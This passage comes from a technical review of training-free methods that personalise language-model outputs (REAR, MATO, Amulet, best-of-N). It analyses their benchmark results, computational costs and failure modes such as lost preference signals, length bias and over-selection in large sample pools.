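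Conflicting preferences are harder to combine. In another example from He and colleagues, the user has a deadline tomorrow and wants both to spend evenings with family and to stay late at work. At low weights, the model discussed both sides sensibly. With both weights at 2, its answer began to break down: "spend time at evenings to endure families critical projects have deadlines". The weights add up even when the preferences conflict, so two weights of 2 give the question-only output a coefficient of −3, the same as a single λ of 4. The researchers name the difficulty of combining contexts as the method's main limitation.

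A weighted sum also can't reward balance between preferences. For example, three equally relevant candidates might have preference terms of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, and 2 and 2. The third may well be the best for a user who wants both preferences respected, but it never scores highest. With both weights set to λ, its preference terms add 4λ to its score, while those of the other two add 5λ. Shifting weight toward one preference favors the candidate that satisfies only that preference.

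### Adjusting the weights during generation

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, address this by changing the weights as the response develops. Their method works token by token. It keeps a running total R_k of the preference term for each preference k (multiplied by a constant), and before each new token it sets that preference's weight to

w_k ∝ (initial weight) × exp(−R_k / τ)

The weights always sum to one. Weight shifts from preferences the response has served well so far to those it has neglected. The parameter τ controls how far the weights can move from those the user asked for. If two preferences start with equal weights and have totals of 3 and 1, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88 at τ = 1, the value used in the experiments. At τ = 10, they would be 0.45 and 0.55.

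MATO then takes the next-token probabilities under each preference alone, raises them to these weights, and multiplies them together with the probabilities under one prompt that lists all the preferences. Finally, it runs 80 rounds of the loop from Amulet to amplify the difference between this product and the probabilities under the question alone.

As with Amulet, a fixed weight can replace the loop. At MATO's settings (α = 0.5, a penalty strength of 1 and η = 10), 80 rounds multiply the log of the product by about 1.94 and subtract 0.94 times the question-only log-probability. The product already contains two full sets of probabilities, so the coefficients sum to about 2.9 instead of 1. This is the same as steering with a total λ of only about 1.3 while sampling at a temperature of about 0.34. MATO therefore emphasizes preferences only mildly, and half of that emphasis comes from the fixed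 prompt, which the adjustable weights don't affect. The low effective temperature could help MATO in any comparison where all methods sample at the same nominal temperature.

Luo and colleagues tested it on 945 questions from the Multifaceted dataset, each with four preferences. GPT-4o graded every response from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table gives the average grade, followed by the average of each response's lowest grade.

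| Model | All preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.78 / 1.64 | 2.97 / 1.80 | 2.99 / 1.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.07 / 2.00 | 2.99 / 1.88 | 3.23 / 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.19 / 3.23 | 4.28 / 3.39 | 4.30 / 3.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.97 / 2.96 | 4.03 / 3.10 | 4.08 / 3.22 |

MATO was ahead on all four models, but on three of them its average was within 0.05 of that of OPAD, which treats the four preferences as a single text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the two had the same average on Qwen3-8B. Amulet did much worse than a plain prompt, averaging 2.92 on Llama-3.1-8B against the prompt's 3.97. Luo and colleagues blame Amulet's single combined preference signal, but OPAD uses one too. A likelier cause is the weight on the preference, since Amulet's usual settings correspond to a λ between 5 and 6, and OPAD's to 2 or less.

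The better argument for MATO is that its gains on the preferences, unlike OPAD's, evidently did not make responses less helpful. GPT-4o also graded how well each response met the original request, apart from the preferences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain prompt scored 4.06, OPAD 3.58 and MATO 4.11. On Qwen3-8B, the scores were 4.28, 4.14 and 4.33 in the same order.

Adjusting the weights matters more when there are more preferences. MATO and OPAD both averaged 4.33 with two preferences, barely above the plain prompt's 4.31. With six, MATO scored 3.88, OPAD 3.65 and the plain prompt 3.51. MATO's extra passes raised its time per token from 0.16 seconds with two preferences to 0.56 with ten when they ran one after another. Running them in parallel kept it at 0.15 seconds or below, compared with 0.06 for the plain prompt. Luo and colleagues say a plain prompt may be preferable for two to four preferences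 where speed matters.

The weakest step is comparing the running totals of different preferences. A request for a playful tone may change the probability of nearly every sentence, while a request for accuracy may change very few, so the first total would grow faster even if the response served both equally well. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the totals aren't calibrated to a common scale. When they checked the totals against the judges' grades, the totals correctly identified the best-served and worst-served preferences 76% to 83% of the time. The totals also grow with length, so an early imbalance can still dominate the weights much later. On 100 questions, using a moving average that gradually reduces the weight of older tokens raised the average grade from 2.76 to 2.88.

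Best-of-N could use the same idea without the loop. A program would save one preference term per preference for each candidate, divide each term by its spread across the pool to put them on a similar scale, and add λ times the *smallest* of them to the relevance term. In the example with three candidates, the balanced response would then win at any positive λ. λ would need separate tuning, because a weight of 20 on a rescaled term doesn't have the same effect as it does in REAR.

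## Testing whether responses improve, and at what cost

λ is tuned to a set of grades, so the quality of the grading limits how good the result can be. Zhang and colleagues test REAR mainly on three benchmarks of preference-following and role-play, and they use GPT-4.1 to grade every task that has no single correct answer.

### What the benchmarks measure

PrefEval contains 1,000 preference-question pairs on 20 everyday topics, such as restaurants, fitness and pets. Zhao and colleagues express each preference in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In the choice-based form, the assistant offers several options, and the user reveals the preference by accepting or rejecting some of them. In the persona-driven form, the user talks about something else for four to eight turns and mentions the preference only once, in passing.

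For the explicit and persona-driven forms, the model writes a free-form response, and a model judge answers yes or no to whether the response violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a preference, and is helpful. Under the original rules, a response passes if it is helpful and doesn't violate the preference. The other two answers only sort the violations into types, so a reply that restates the user's dislike of games and then recommends an app with badges would fail. Zhang and colleagues use the same kinds of check but describe their final score only as an aggregate, so acknowledging the preference may raise it.

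Zhao and colleagues hand-checked 200 decisions made by their judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that 5% were wrong. *REAR* includes no similar check of GPT-4.1. Random errors would do little harm. If a judge fails 5% of good responses and passes 5% of bad ones, the measured gap between two methods shrinks by a tenth. A judge that favours responses for mentioning the preference would be a bigger problem, because it could create a gap where none exists.

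In the implicit-choice task, only one of the four options fits the preference, so guessing would score 25% and no judge is necessary.

In Multifaceted Bench, each item has a synthetic system message, a set of reference answers and its own grading criteria. The judge grades the response from 1 to 5 on each criterion and a program averages the grades. The published scores are around 75, so they evidently use a 100-point scale. One point on that scale equals 0.04 or 0.05 on the original, depending on how the grades were converted.

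Ping-Pong tests role-play over several turns, with the character as the preference. A second model plays the user, and the judge rates the whole conversation for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. Only staying in character closely resembles following a preference. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play the user instead of the benchmark's usual GPT-4o mini. They point out that this change may lower all the scores but applies to every method.

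### The main results

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Self-judging" is best-of-16 in which the same model grades its own responses.

| Task | Greedy | Self-judging | Amulet | Linear Alignment | REAR, best-of-16 | REAR, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Implicit choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
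| Implicit preference | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the table as an 11.6% improvement of tree search over greedy decoding, which is the relative increase in the average of the five rows, from about 45.8 to 51.0. Because the rows have different scales, Ping-Pong hardly affects the average, and the three PrefEval tasks account for 94% of the increase. The mean of the five percentage gains (18%) and their median (10%) would be equally defensible summaries. The mean is higher mostly because of one 59% gain, from 12.0 to 19.1.

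Tree search gains 10.7 points on explicit preferences and 7.1 on each of the implicit tasks, but only 1.5 on Multifaceted Bench, or less than a tenth of a grade. It still fails about four times out of five on implicit preferences.

The table has no error margins. If each PrefEval task used all 1,000 questions, the difference between two scores near 70 would have a standard error of about two points, or somewhat less because the methods answer the same questions. Gains of seven points would then be very unlikely to be chance, but the 0.6-point gap between Linear Alignment and tree search on implicit choice would be too small to distinguish from chance.

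On PrefEval, Linear Alignment nearly matches REAR on implicit choice but does worse than greedy decoding on explicit preferences. Zhao and colleagues recommend the multiple-choice format as an efficient substitute for grading free responses, because the two formats gave similar results across their models and prompting methods (a correlation of 0.73). Linear Alignment's results show that this agreement may not hold for methods that change the model's probabilities. Small changes at every token can spoil a long response without changing which of four options the model chooses, so tests of these methods should grade free responses too.

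Self-judging is the fairest comparison in the table because it also selects from 16 samples. REAR's best-of-16 beats it by 5.1 points on explicit preferences, 3.5 on implicit choice and 3.3 on implicit preferences, but by only 0.2 on Multifaceted Bench. But the grading prompt puts self-judging at a disadvantage. It defines a preferred response as one that is "helpful, harmless, and accurately follows instructions", and the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The user's preference appears in the system message, but respecting it isn't an explicit grading criterion. Adding that criterion might well have narrowed the gap.

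### A second model and a trained reward model

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, REAR beat self-judging as well as greedy decoding.

| Task | Greedy | Self-judging | REAR, best-of-16 | REAR, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference | 74.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Implicit choice | 76.4 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 73.5 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

The pattern is the same as on Qwen, which makes it unlikely that the PrefEval gains depend on some peculiarity of that model.

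Zhang and colleagues did not run Amulet or Linear Alignment on Llama, which would have been a harder test for REAR. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested their own method, Amulet, it had the highest score in all 16 combinations of dataset and preference on this Llama model, but in only 9 of 16 on Qwen2-7B. REAR's comparison therefore uses a model closely related to the one on which Amulet did worst. The preferences also differ, since those in Amulet's experiments were for particular styles and those in PrefEval are for avoiding particular content.

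Zhang and colleagues also compared REAR with Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a trained reward model about the same size as Qwen. With best-of-N, REAR did better on three of four tasks. They report this comparison only in a chart, and elsewhere describe the two methods as comparable when the number of samples varies. Matching a trained reward model without any training is a good result, but Skywork's model is general-purpose. A reward model trained on people's differing preferences would be a stronger baseline.

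### Maths and images

For maths problems, the preference text was the instruction to act as a rigorous mathematician, and the baseline was majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the samples. According to Zhang and colleagues, REAR generally did better on four problem sets (MATH500, AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23), with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct and up to 64 samples. They show this as curves without a table of values, and they don't say whether the majority-voting samples were prompted with the same instruction. If not, the instruction itself could explain part of REAR's lead.

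The paper's wording suggests that REAR chose its maths answers by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. If so, negative scores can make the rule pick an answer with fewer and lower-scoring solutions. Suppose ten solutions give the answer 12 and score −50 each, and one solution gives 15 and scores −60. The totals are −500 and −60, so 15 wins despite having the lowest individual score. If every score were 100 higher, the totals would be 500 and 40, and 12 would win.

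The derivation of REAR's score does not justify adding scores across solutions that share an answer. It drops a constant, Z₀, which doesn't affect comparisons between single responses but does affect comparisons between sums, because a sum over ten solutions contains it ten times and a sum over one contains it once. Hugging Face could add its scores because they were estimated probabilities, which are never negative and have a fixed zero. For REAR, a safer rule is to subtract the highest score in the pool from every score, divide by a scale chosen on separate problems, exponentiate, and add the results for each answer. The constant then cancels, and every solution adds a positive amount to its answer's total.

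The image experiment used MMHal-Bench, which tests whether a model's answers about a picture match the picture. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and the preference text was an instruction to keep to the facts and express uncertainty where appropriate. The hallucination rate, the share of answers with unsupported claims, fell from 28.12% with greedy decoding to 23.96% with self-judging and 21.87% with REAR. The benchmark's overall score rose from 78.99 with greedy decoding to 80.21 with self-judging and 84.20 with REAR.

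These rates correspond to 27, 23 and 21 answers, apparently out of 96 questions. REAR's advantage is six answers over greedy decoding and two over self-judging. Six answers is about one standard error, so the experiment provides little evidence that REAR reduces hallucinations. It is also unclear whether greedy decoding received the preference text. If it didn't, the instruction to keep to the facts may account for some of the difference.

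### What a response costs

Zhang and colleagues timed each method on PrefEval's explicit task, using eight GPUs with 96 GB of memory each.

| Method | Seconds per response | Relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.20 | 1 |
| REAR, best-of-16 | 2.80 | 14 |
| Self-judging, best-of-16 | 4.00 | 20 |
| External reward model, best-of-16 | 4.70 | 23.5 |
| Linear Alignment | 6.19 | 31 |
| REAR, tree search | 9.60 | 48 |
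| Amulet | 18.34 | 92 |

The paper's latency figures are probably total running time divided by the number of responses. Greedy decoding takes 0.20 seconds per response and produces 5 responses per second, and the other methods' figures are also reciprocals of each other. If so, the figures measure how much computing time each response uses, rather than how long one user would wait. A single user of best-of-16 would wait about as long as it takes to generate the longest of 16 simultaneous responses, plus the time for scoring. The user would also see nothing until the program had chosen a response, whereas a token-level method can display text as it generates.

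REAR is the fastest of the best-of-N methods at choosing a response. Self-judging takes 1.2 seconds longer because the model has to reread each response and write a verdict, and the external reward model takes 1.9 seconds longer. These savings matter only if one has already decided to generate 16 responses. REAR costs 14 times as much as an ordinary response. The cost of generating text grows very roughly with a model's size, so the same money might buy one ordinary response from a model with about 100 billion parameters, an alternative the paper doesn't test.

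Tree search takes 3.4 times as long as best-of-16 with a similar sample budget. At every line break, the program waits for the slowest of the 16 lines, scores them all and starts again. In the 9.6 seconds that tree search takes, best-of-N could generate and score about 55 responses. Zhang and colleagues found that more samples improve the results, with diminishing returns, and that tree search does better with a small budget. But they measure the budget in samples, so we don't know which method is better given the same running time. Tree search scores 3.6 points higher than best-of-16 on explicit preferences, which may justify the extra time, but 0.4 points higher on implicit choice.

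The times for Linear Alignment and Amulet reflect the software more than the methods. Both need two runs of the model per token, which should take about twice as long as greedy decoding, not 31 or 92 times as long. REAR ran on vLLM, an engine built for speed, while the other two ran on the code released with Amulet. On that same code, Amulet took 12 seconds longer than Linear Alignment, so its repeated optimisation appears to add a significant amount of time, although Zhang, Bai and colleagues call the addition negligible. Most of that extra time is avoidable, since a single step can replace Amulet's 60 rounds.

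### Missing comparisons

REAR's published tables have no λ = 1 control, except for tree search on Ping-Pong. They also don't include the result of picking one of the 16 samples at random. A random pick would probably do slightly worse than greedy decoding, because sampling sometimes selects poor tokens. The response with the highest log-probability under the full prompt might do better than greedy decoding. It is unknown how much of the 7.1-point gain on explicit preferences would remain after allowing for this.

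Implicit choice is an indirect test of reweighting. If a response is only a letter, greedy decoding returns the most probable letter, and best-of-16 at λ = 1 nearly always does too. REAR's gain of 6.7 points would then come entirely from reweighting.

Amulet's result makes this reading doubtful. For a one-letter answer, Amulet applies the same formula as REAR, with λ at about 5.6. REAR scored around 77 at weights of both 3 and 10, so Amulet should have scored about 77 too, but it scored 70.4. Either the model writes more than a letter, in which case the argument fails, or the two programs differ in some other way. Publishing the responses would show which explanation is right.

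The evaluation also omits a more practical baseline, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's earlier preference. Zhao and colleagues tested this reminder on all 20 topics, with ten turns of unrelated conversation after the preference. Accuracy rose from 10% to 85% for Llama 3 8B and from 17% to 90% for Mistral 7B, but only from 12% to 46% for Llama 3 70B. Across the same ten-turn gap, REAR's tree search raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 8.5 to only 20.7. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and judges differ, but the reminder adds almost no computation. It should be the first baseline for any method that takes 14 times as much computation as an ordinary response.

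The token-level baselines were also tuned less than REAR. Zhang and colleagues ran Amulet and Linear Alignment with default settings, while REAR's main results use the best of several weights for each task. Zhang, Bai and colleagues chose Amulet's defaults partly by testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a preference for creative answers. PrefEval tests very different preferences, such as avoiding jazz in New Orleans, and a smaller weight might have suited it better. The comparison also omits Context Steering and OPAD, which use the same contrast with smaller weights.

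All the models in REAR's experiments have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues say they chose models with moderate scores to leave room for improvement. A stronger model may leave less room. On PrefEval's restaurant questions at ten turns, for example, o1-preview followed the preference 98% of the time with a reminder and 50% without one. But the contrast between prompts evidently still affects larger models. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried Amulet on Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, the reward-model score for concise answers rose from 0.51 with an ordinary prompt to 0.62 with Amulet. Amulet did best on all four preferences with that model, but on only half of the tests with two models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

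### A comparison of seven methods on toxicity

In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) compare seven ways of personalising a model without training it. The seven include two methods related to REAR, but not REAR itself. The researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which people rate models' responses, to estimate how much each person minds six kinds of toxic language, such as insults, threats and profanity. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward each person's profile and measured error as the difference in toxicity between the new response and the one the person had rated highest.

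| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | 47.4% |
| Shifting the model's internal activations | 34.6% |
| Choosing tokens with a toxicity classifier | 33.6% |
| Best-of-N with a toxicity classifier, two versions | 31.2% and 28.5% |
| Contrasting a desirable with an undesirable style at each token | 28.9% |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 28.4% |

Prompting came first by a wide margin. The order of the rest is uncertain because some results had a standard deviation of more than eight points across three runs.

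Diaconescu and colleagues then tested whether the improvement was personal, since a method that makes all text milder will move closer to most people's preferred responses without being tailored to any individual. They checked whether each person's largest reductions came in the categories that person minded most, and compared the result with the one they got after shuffling the profiles among people. Prompting and the contrast between styles were among the least personalised methods, while both versions of best-of-N were more targeted. Prompting also had the lowest accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

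The contrast method is close to Context Steering with a pair of opposite statements, so its poor results are some evidence against token-level methods. The evidence is weak because the method received only each person's most sensitive category, which left little information to personalise with. The success of best-of-N is encouraging for REAR's way of choosing responses but doesn't test REAR's score, since a toxicity classifier ranked the responses.

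The shuffling test matters more for REAR than the ranking does. The usual answer to a PrefEval question violates the preference, so any method that favours unusual answers could score higher, even without responding to the preference. A large λ reduces the advantage of usual answers, so part of REAR's gain might come from this effect.

### How to separate sampling from reweighting

One experiment could answer most of these questions for best-of-N. Every method would choose from the same pool of responses to each prompt, so the methods would differ only in how they choose.

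1. Pick a value of λ on a separate set of questions.
2. For each test question, sample 16 responses from the full prompt and save both terms for each response.
3. Select five responses from the pool: one at random, the one with the highest score at λ = 1, the one with the highest score at the chosen λ, the one with the highest score at the chosen λ when the preference text in the scoring pass comes from another user, and the one that self-judging prefers when the prompt asks directly about the user's preference.
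4. Have the judge grade these responses against the real user's preference, without knowing how the program chose them.
5. Compare the grades question by question.

Comparing the response at λ = 1 with the random one shows how much choosing probable responses helps, and comparing it with the response at the chosen λ shows how much reweighting adds. On explicit preferences, for example, REAR's best-of-16 scored 74.1, which is 7.1 points above greedy decoding. If λ = 1 scored 72, reweighting would account for only 2.1 of those points, whereas if it scored 67, reweighting would account for all of them.

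The borrowed preference text serves the same purpose as shuffling the profiles. It should come from a different topic so that it doesn't happen to suit the question. If it produced nearly the same improvement as the user's own text, REAR would be rewarding unusual answers rather than answers that fit this user's preference. This test requires a third set of log-probabilities for each response, computed with the borrowed text in the prompt, but no new sampling.

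The experiment needs many questions to detect small gains. If two selection rules lead to different verdicts on 20% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points. The experiment could then detect a gain of three points, but not reliably a gain of one. Grading up to five responses per question means at most 5,000 responses, and fewer if the rules sometimes agree. That is feasible, but PrefEval's four checks each require a separate call to the judge, so there could be up to 20,000 calls.

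A second pool, sampled from the full prompt with the reminder added, would show whether reweighting still helps when the prompt already includes the reminder. It would also show whether one ordinary response with the reminder is as good as the best of 16 without it. Tree search can't use these pools, so it needs separate runs, some at λ = 1 and others with lines chosen at random.

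## How the method fails and how to detect it

REAR returns a poor response either because the pool contains no good one or because the score ranks a worse one above it. Grading every response in a few dozen pools shows which is happening. If most pools contain no suitable response, the prompt needs to be changed, and no change to the score will help. If suitable responses are present but often ranked below worse ones, the problem is the score or its weight.

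### The preference is too far back in the conversation

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of inserting up to 100 turns of other conversation, or about 16,000 tokens, between the preference and the question.

| Turns in between | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference, greedy | 67.0 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Explicit preference, best-of-16 | 74.1 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
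| Explicit preference, tree search | 77.7 | 33.4 | 20.7 | 16.6 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Implicit choice, greedy | 71.5 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| Implicit choice, best-of-16 | 78.2 | 52.6 | 50.1 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 41.7 |
| Implicit choice, tree search | 78.6 | 52.5 | 49.1 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 42.5 |

For explicit preferences, tree search helped most when five turns separated the preference from the question. It scored 20.1 points higher than greedy decoding there, compared with 10.7 points higher when no turns separated them. After five turns, the preference apparently still affected the model's probabilities, but too weakly to change its usual answer. By 100 turns the gain had shrunk to 3.2 points, and more than nine in ten responses still failed.

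At every length, REAR beat the other methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, which they present as evidence of robustness. Self-judging gained only 2.7 points at five turns and nothing at 20, and Amulet and Linear Alignment ran out of memory. But a score of 7.2 is of little use, even though it is well above 4.0.

A likely explanation is that λ multiplies everything in the preference term, including noise. Suppose the gamified app and the study group have preference terms of −2 and +1 when the preference is next to the question, and −0.02 and +0.01 after a long conversation. The order is still right, but the study group can overcome the app's lead of 5 in relevance only if λ exceeds about 167. Now suppose that rounding errors and accidental effects of the changed prompt move each term by about 0.5. The order is then close to random, and raising λ makes the choice depend more on noise.

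The problem may also lie in the pool of samples. If every sample had a 4% chance of success, the greedy rate at 100 turns, 48% of pools of 16 would contain a success, but best-of-16 scored only 5.6%. Either the successes are concentrated in a few easy questions, so most pools contain none, or the score doesn't rank them highest. The multiple-choice results suggest that the model retains some information about the preference, since even greedy decoding stays well above the 25% expected from guessing.

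A practitioner can test for a lost signal by computing the preference term twice on the same pool with the same question-only prompt, once with the preference text in its original place and once with it directly before the question. If the two versions rank the pool very differently, the distant preference text no longer provides a usable signal, and tuning λ will not help.

The remedy is to repeat the preference next to the question, for both sampling and scoring. This takes little extra work, because anyone who can build a question-only prompt has already located the preference text. PrefEval's results suggest that repeating the preference works better than pointing back to it. The one-sentence reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro to 91% at ten turns, but with the same reminder the model scored 5% after 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2%. Only o1-preview stayed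 at 98%. Retrieval, which copies the most relevant earlier exchanges back into the prompt, did best on most of the models in the wider comparison. Zhao and colleagues also found that models followed preferences better when a conversation contained several, even conflicting ones, and suggest that each mention draws attention to the others. Newer models may keep track of a preference for longer.

### The preference is not stated

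REAR needs a preference text, and many users never write one. They show their preferences by accepting some suggestions and rejecting others, or by mentioning a taste while talking about something else. Using the whole earlier conversation as the preference text would also remove its topic, its tone and any facts the user supplied from the question-only prompt. The preference term would then reward responses for resembling the conversation in all these respects.

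On PrefEval, REAR's tree search scored 77.7 with explicit preferences but only 19.1 with implicit ones, which appear once in a dialogue of several turns. The difficulty of inferring the preference explains only part of this drop. When five turns of conversation followed an explicit preference, the method scored 33.4, so distance from the preference could alone account for most of the drop.

The simplest remedy is to have a model read the conversation and write the user's preference as one sentence, which becomes the preference text. REAR then applies the full weight λ to any mistake in that sentence. If the model infers "dislikes technology" from a complaint about one app, REAR will favour responses that avoid computers altogether. A developer can measure the effect of these mistakes by writing the correct preference by hand for a sample of conversations and comparing the results with those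 from the inferred text.

Other methods, such as Drift, learn from a user's choices. Reward factorisation treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few rewards that all users share. Learning the shared rewards takes comparisons from many people, but a handful of choices may then be enough to estimate a new user's weights.

REAR's terms could play the part of the shared rewards. A developer would write several candidate preference texts, such as "I like studying with other people" and "I like short answers", and compute a preference term D_k for each text k. The user then chooses between pairs of responses, and a logistic regression finds the weights w_k that best explain the choices:

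P(user prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_k w_k × [D_k(y) − D_k(y′)]))

The weights could then replace the separate λ's in the score for several preferences, though their overall scale would still need tuning. The user's behaviour would determine how much each preference counts, so the method would work for people who can't put their tastes into words. It can't find a preference that no candidate text describes.

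Information theory gives a rough estimate of how many choices it takes to identify a user's preference. Picking one of ten equally likely preferences requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A yes-or-no choice provides at most one bit, so four perfectly reliable choices could be enough. If each choice reflects the preference only 80% of the time, it provides at most 0.28 bits, and about twelve choices are needed. With fewer, the regression will fit noise, so the weights should start from typical values and move only as evidence accumulates.

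### Larger pools find more of the score's errors

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response in the pool, which may have scored high because it is good or because the score is wrong. About half the time, the chosen response comes from the top 4% of the score's distribution with 16 samples, and from roughly the top 1% with 64. A score that ranks typical responses well can therefore still lead to bad choices at large N.

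*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how quality changes as the number of samples, N, grows without limit. It models the score as true quality plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every response, quality keeps improving with more samples. With somewhat heavier tails, quality levels off, and with very heavy tails it eventually falls back to the average of a random sample.

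The outcome is worse when the spread of the errors depends on quality. Even if every error is normally distributed, best-of-N increasingly picks responses from the quality level where errors vary most as N grows, whether that level is high or low. Extreme scores are much more likely to come from responses with widely varying errors, and differences in true quality matter less as scores become more extreme. If errors vary most among poor responses, best-of-N with a very large pool does worse than choosing at random.

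Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar result for responses that are simply correct or incorrect. When both groups have normally distributed scores, the difference in their means matters most at small N and the difference in their spreads at large N. If correct responses have the higher mean μ_c but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation σ_w, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

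n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

None of this theory was tested on sums of log-ratios, so applying it to REAR is an inference. Suppose λ is so large that only the preference term matters. Responses that suit the user have preference terms averaging 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that talk about the preference without following it average 2, with a larger standard deviation of 3 because some restate the preference at length and others barely mention it. The formula then gives n* ≈ 7. If the second standard deviation is 2.5 instead, n* is about 3,000. Nobody can estimate the standard deviations precisely enough in advance to rely on the formula, so the safe N has to be measured.

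Large positive preference terms warrant particular caution. When the program samples from the full prompt at a temperature of 1.0, the probability of a preference term below −t is at most e^(−t), so fewer than one response in a hundred has a term below −5. No such limit applies to large positive terms, which are the ones best-of-N selects.

The evidence from ordinary reward models is mixed. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few cases where more samples did harm, all of them in code generation. But Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found that more samples could reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With three models generating the answers, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising with N while accuracy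 peaked and then fell. Gui and colleagues saw no clear decline on GSM8K with other reward models, so the danger seems to depend on the reward model as much as on the task.

Zhang and colleagues report that REAR's gains flatten as N grows, and they don't mention a decline. If responses earn a higher aggregate grade for acknowledging the preference, this failure would be slow to show up in that grade.

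To check for over-selection, plot the quality of the chosen response against N, using a grader that sees neither the REAR score nor its terms. This doesn't require new samples for each N. Generate one pool of M responses per question, grade them all, and sort them from the lowest REAR score to the highest. In a random subset of N, the response in position j wins with probability

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

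where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With M = 64 and N = 16, for example, the top response wins 25% of the time and the next one 19%. Weighting the grades by these probabilities gives the expected quality at N. A curve that rises and then falls shows over-selection, and the peak is the largest N worth using. A curve that is still rising at 64 provides no assurance about 256, because rarer errors may appear only in larger pools.

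The peak of a noisy curve can easily be due to chance. Gui and colleagues therefore choose the limit on N from half of the questions and test it on the other half. They consider a limit only if the top-scoring responses in the first half are worse than the average response. Schweisthal and colleagues use a stricter rule. For each N, they compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample, then choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Their estimator needs only one graded response per prompt, plus ungraded samples, which would avoid much of the grading.

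Two other remedies need no grades, but both are risky for REAR because they rely on scores alone, and a reply can get a high score it doesn't deserve. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the scores in a pool, assume that the group with the higher mean is correct, and stop sampling when the other group is close to overtaking it. In REAR, the group with the higher mean could be the replies that restate the preference. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how aggressively the program selects based on how densely the scores cluster near the maximum.

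### Long replies and restated preferences

The relevance term is biased toward short replies, but the preference term tends to favour long ones. When the model samples a token given the full prompt, the expected value of that token's preference term is the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions under the two prompts, which is never negative. Longer replies therefore tend to accumulate larger preference terms, even if the additional text is no better suited to the user.

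A large preference weight λ could turn a bias toward short replies into a bias toward long ones. If an average token has a log-probability of −0.5 under the question-only prompt, adding text raises the score whenever its average preference term per token exceeds 0.5/λ. This threshold is 0.17 at λ = 3 but only 0.025 at λ = 20. The preference term would average about 0.025 if the preference text shifted a choice between two equally likely tokens to 61% against 39%. This reversal follows from the formula, but Zhang and colleagues report no measurements of length or repetition that would confirm it.

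The total preference term may also vary more among longer replies. If the preference terms of individual tokens were independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, their sum would have a standard deviation of 3 over 100 tokens and 5.2 over 300. By the argument about spreads, selecting from a large pool would then favour long replies even if their average preference term were no higher.

Restating the preference raises the score more directly, as with the long reply in the earlier example that mostly repeated the user's dislike of games. Repeating it again should add much less. Once a reply has said "Since you dislike games", those words are in the context under both prompts, so another mention is no longer surprising under the question-only prompt. The usual symptom is therefore probably one conspicuous restatement near the start, not many repetitions. The score can still fail to penalize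 loops, because repetitive text is highly probable under both prompts, so it barely lowers the relevance term and has little effect on the preference term.

The saved log-probabilities make these problems fairly easy to detect.

- Compare the winner's length with the average length of its pool, at λ = 1 and at the chosen weight. If winners get steadily longer as λ rises while an independent grader sees no improvement, the score is rewarding length.
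- Count how many of the preference text's content words appear in the winner, and compare this with the pool's average. This misses paraphrases, but it is quick.
- Add up the preference term sentence by sentence. If 11 of a winner's 12 points come from a sentence that restates the preference, the recommendations themselves have contributed almost nothing.
- Delete the restating sentence and grade the rest. A reply that still suits the user has done more than mention the preference.

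Correcting the length bias by dividing the score by the number of tokens breaks the derivation. The constant Z₀ cancels only when it contributes equally to every candidate's score, and dividing by length gives it more weight in a short reply's score than in a long one's. It is safer to compare only replies of similar length, or to include a length limit in both prompts so that the pool contains fewer very short or very long replies.

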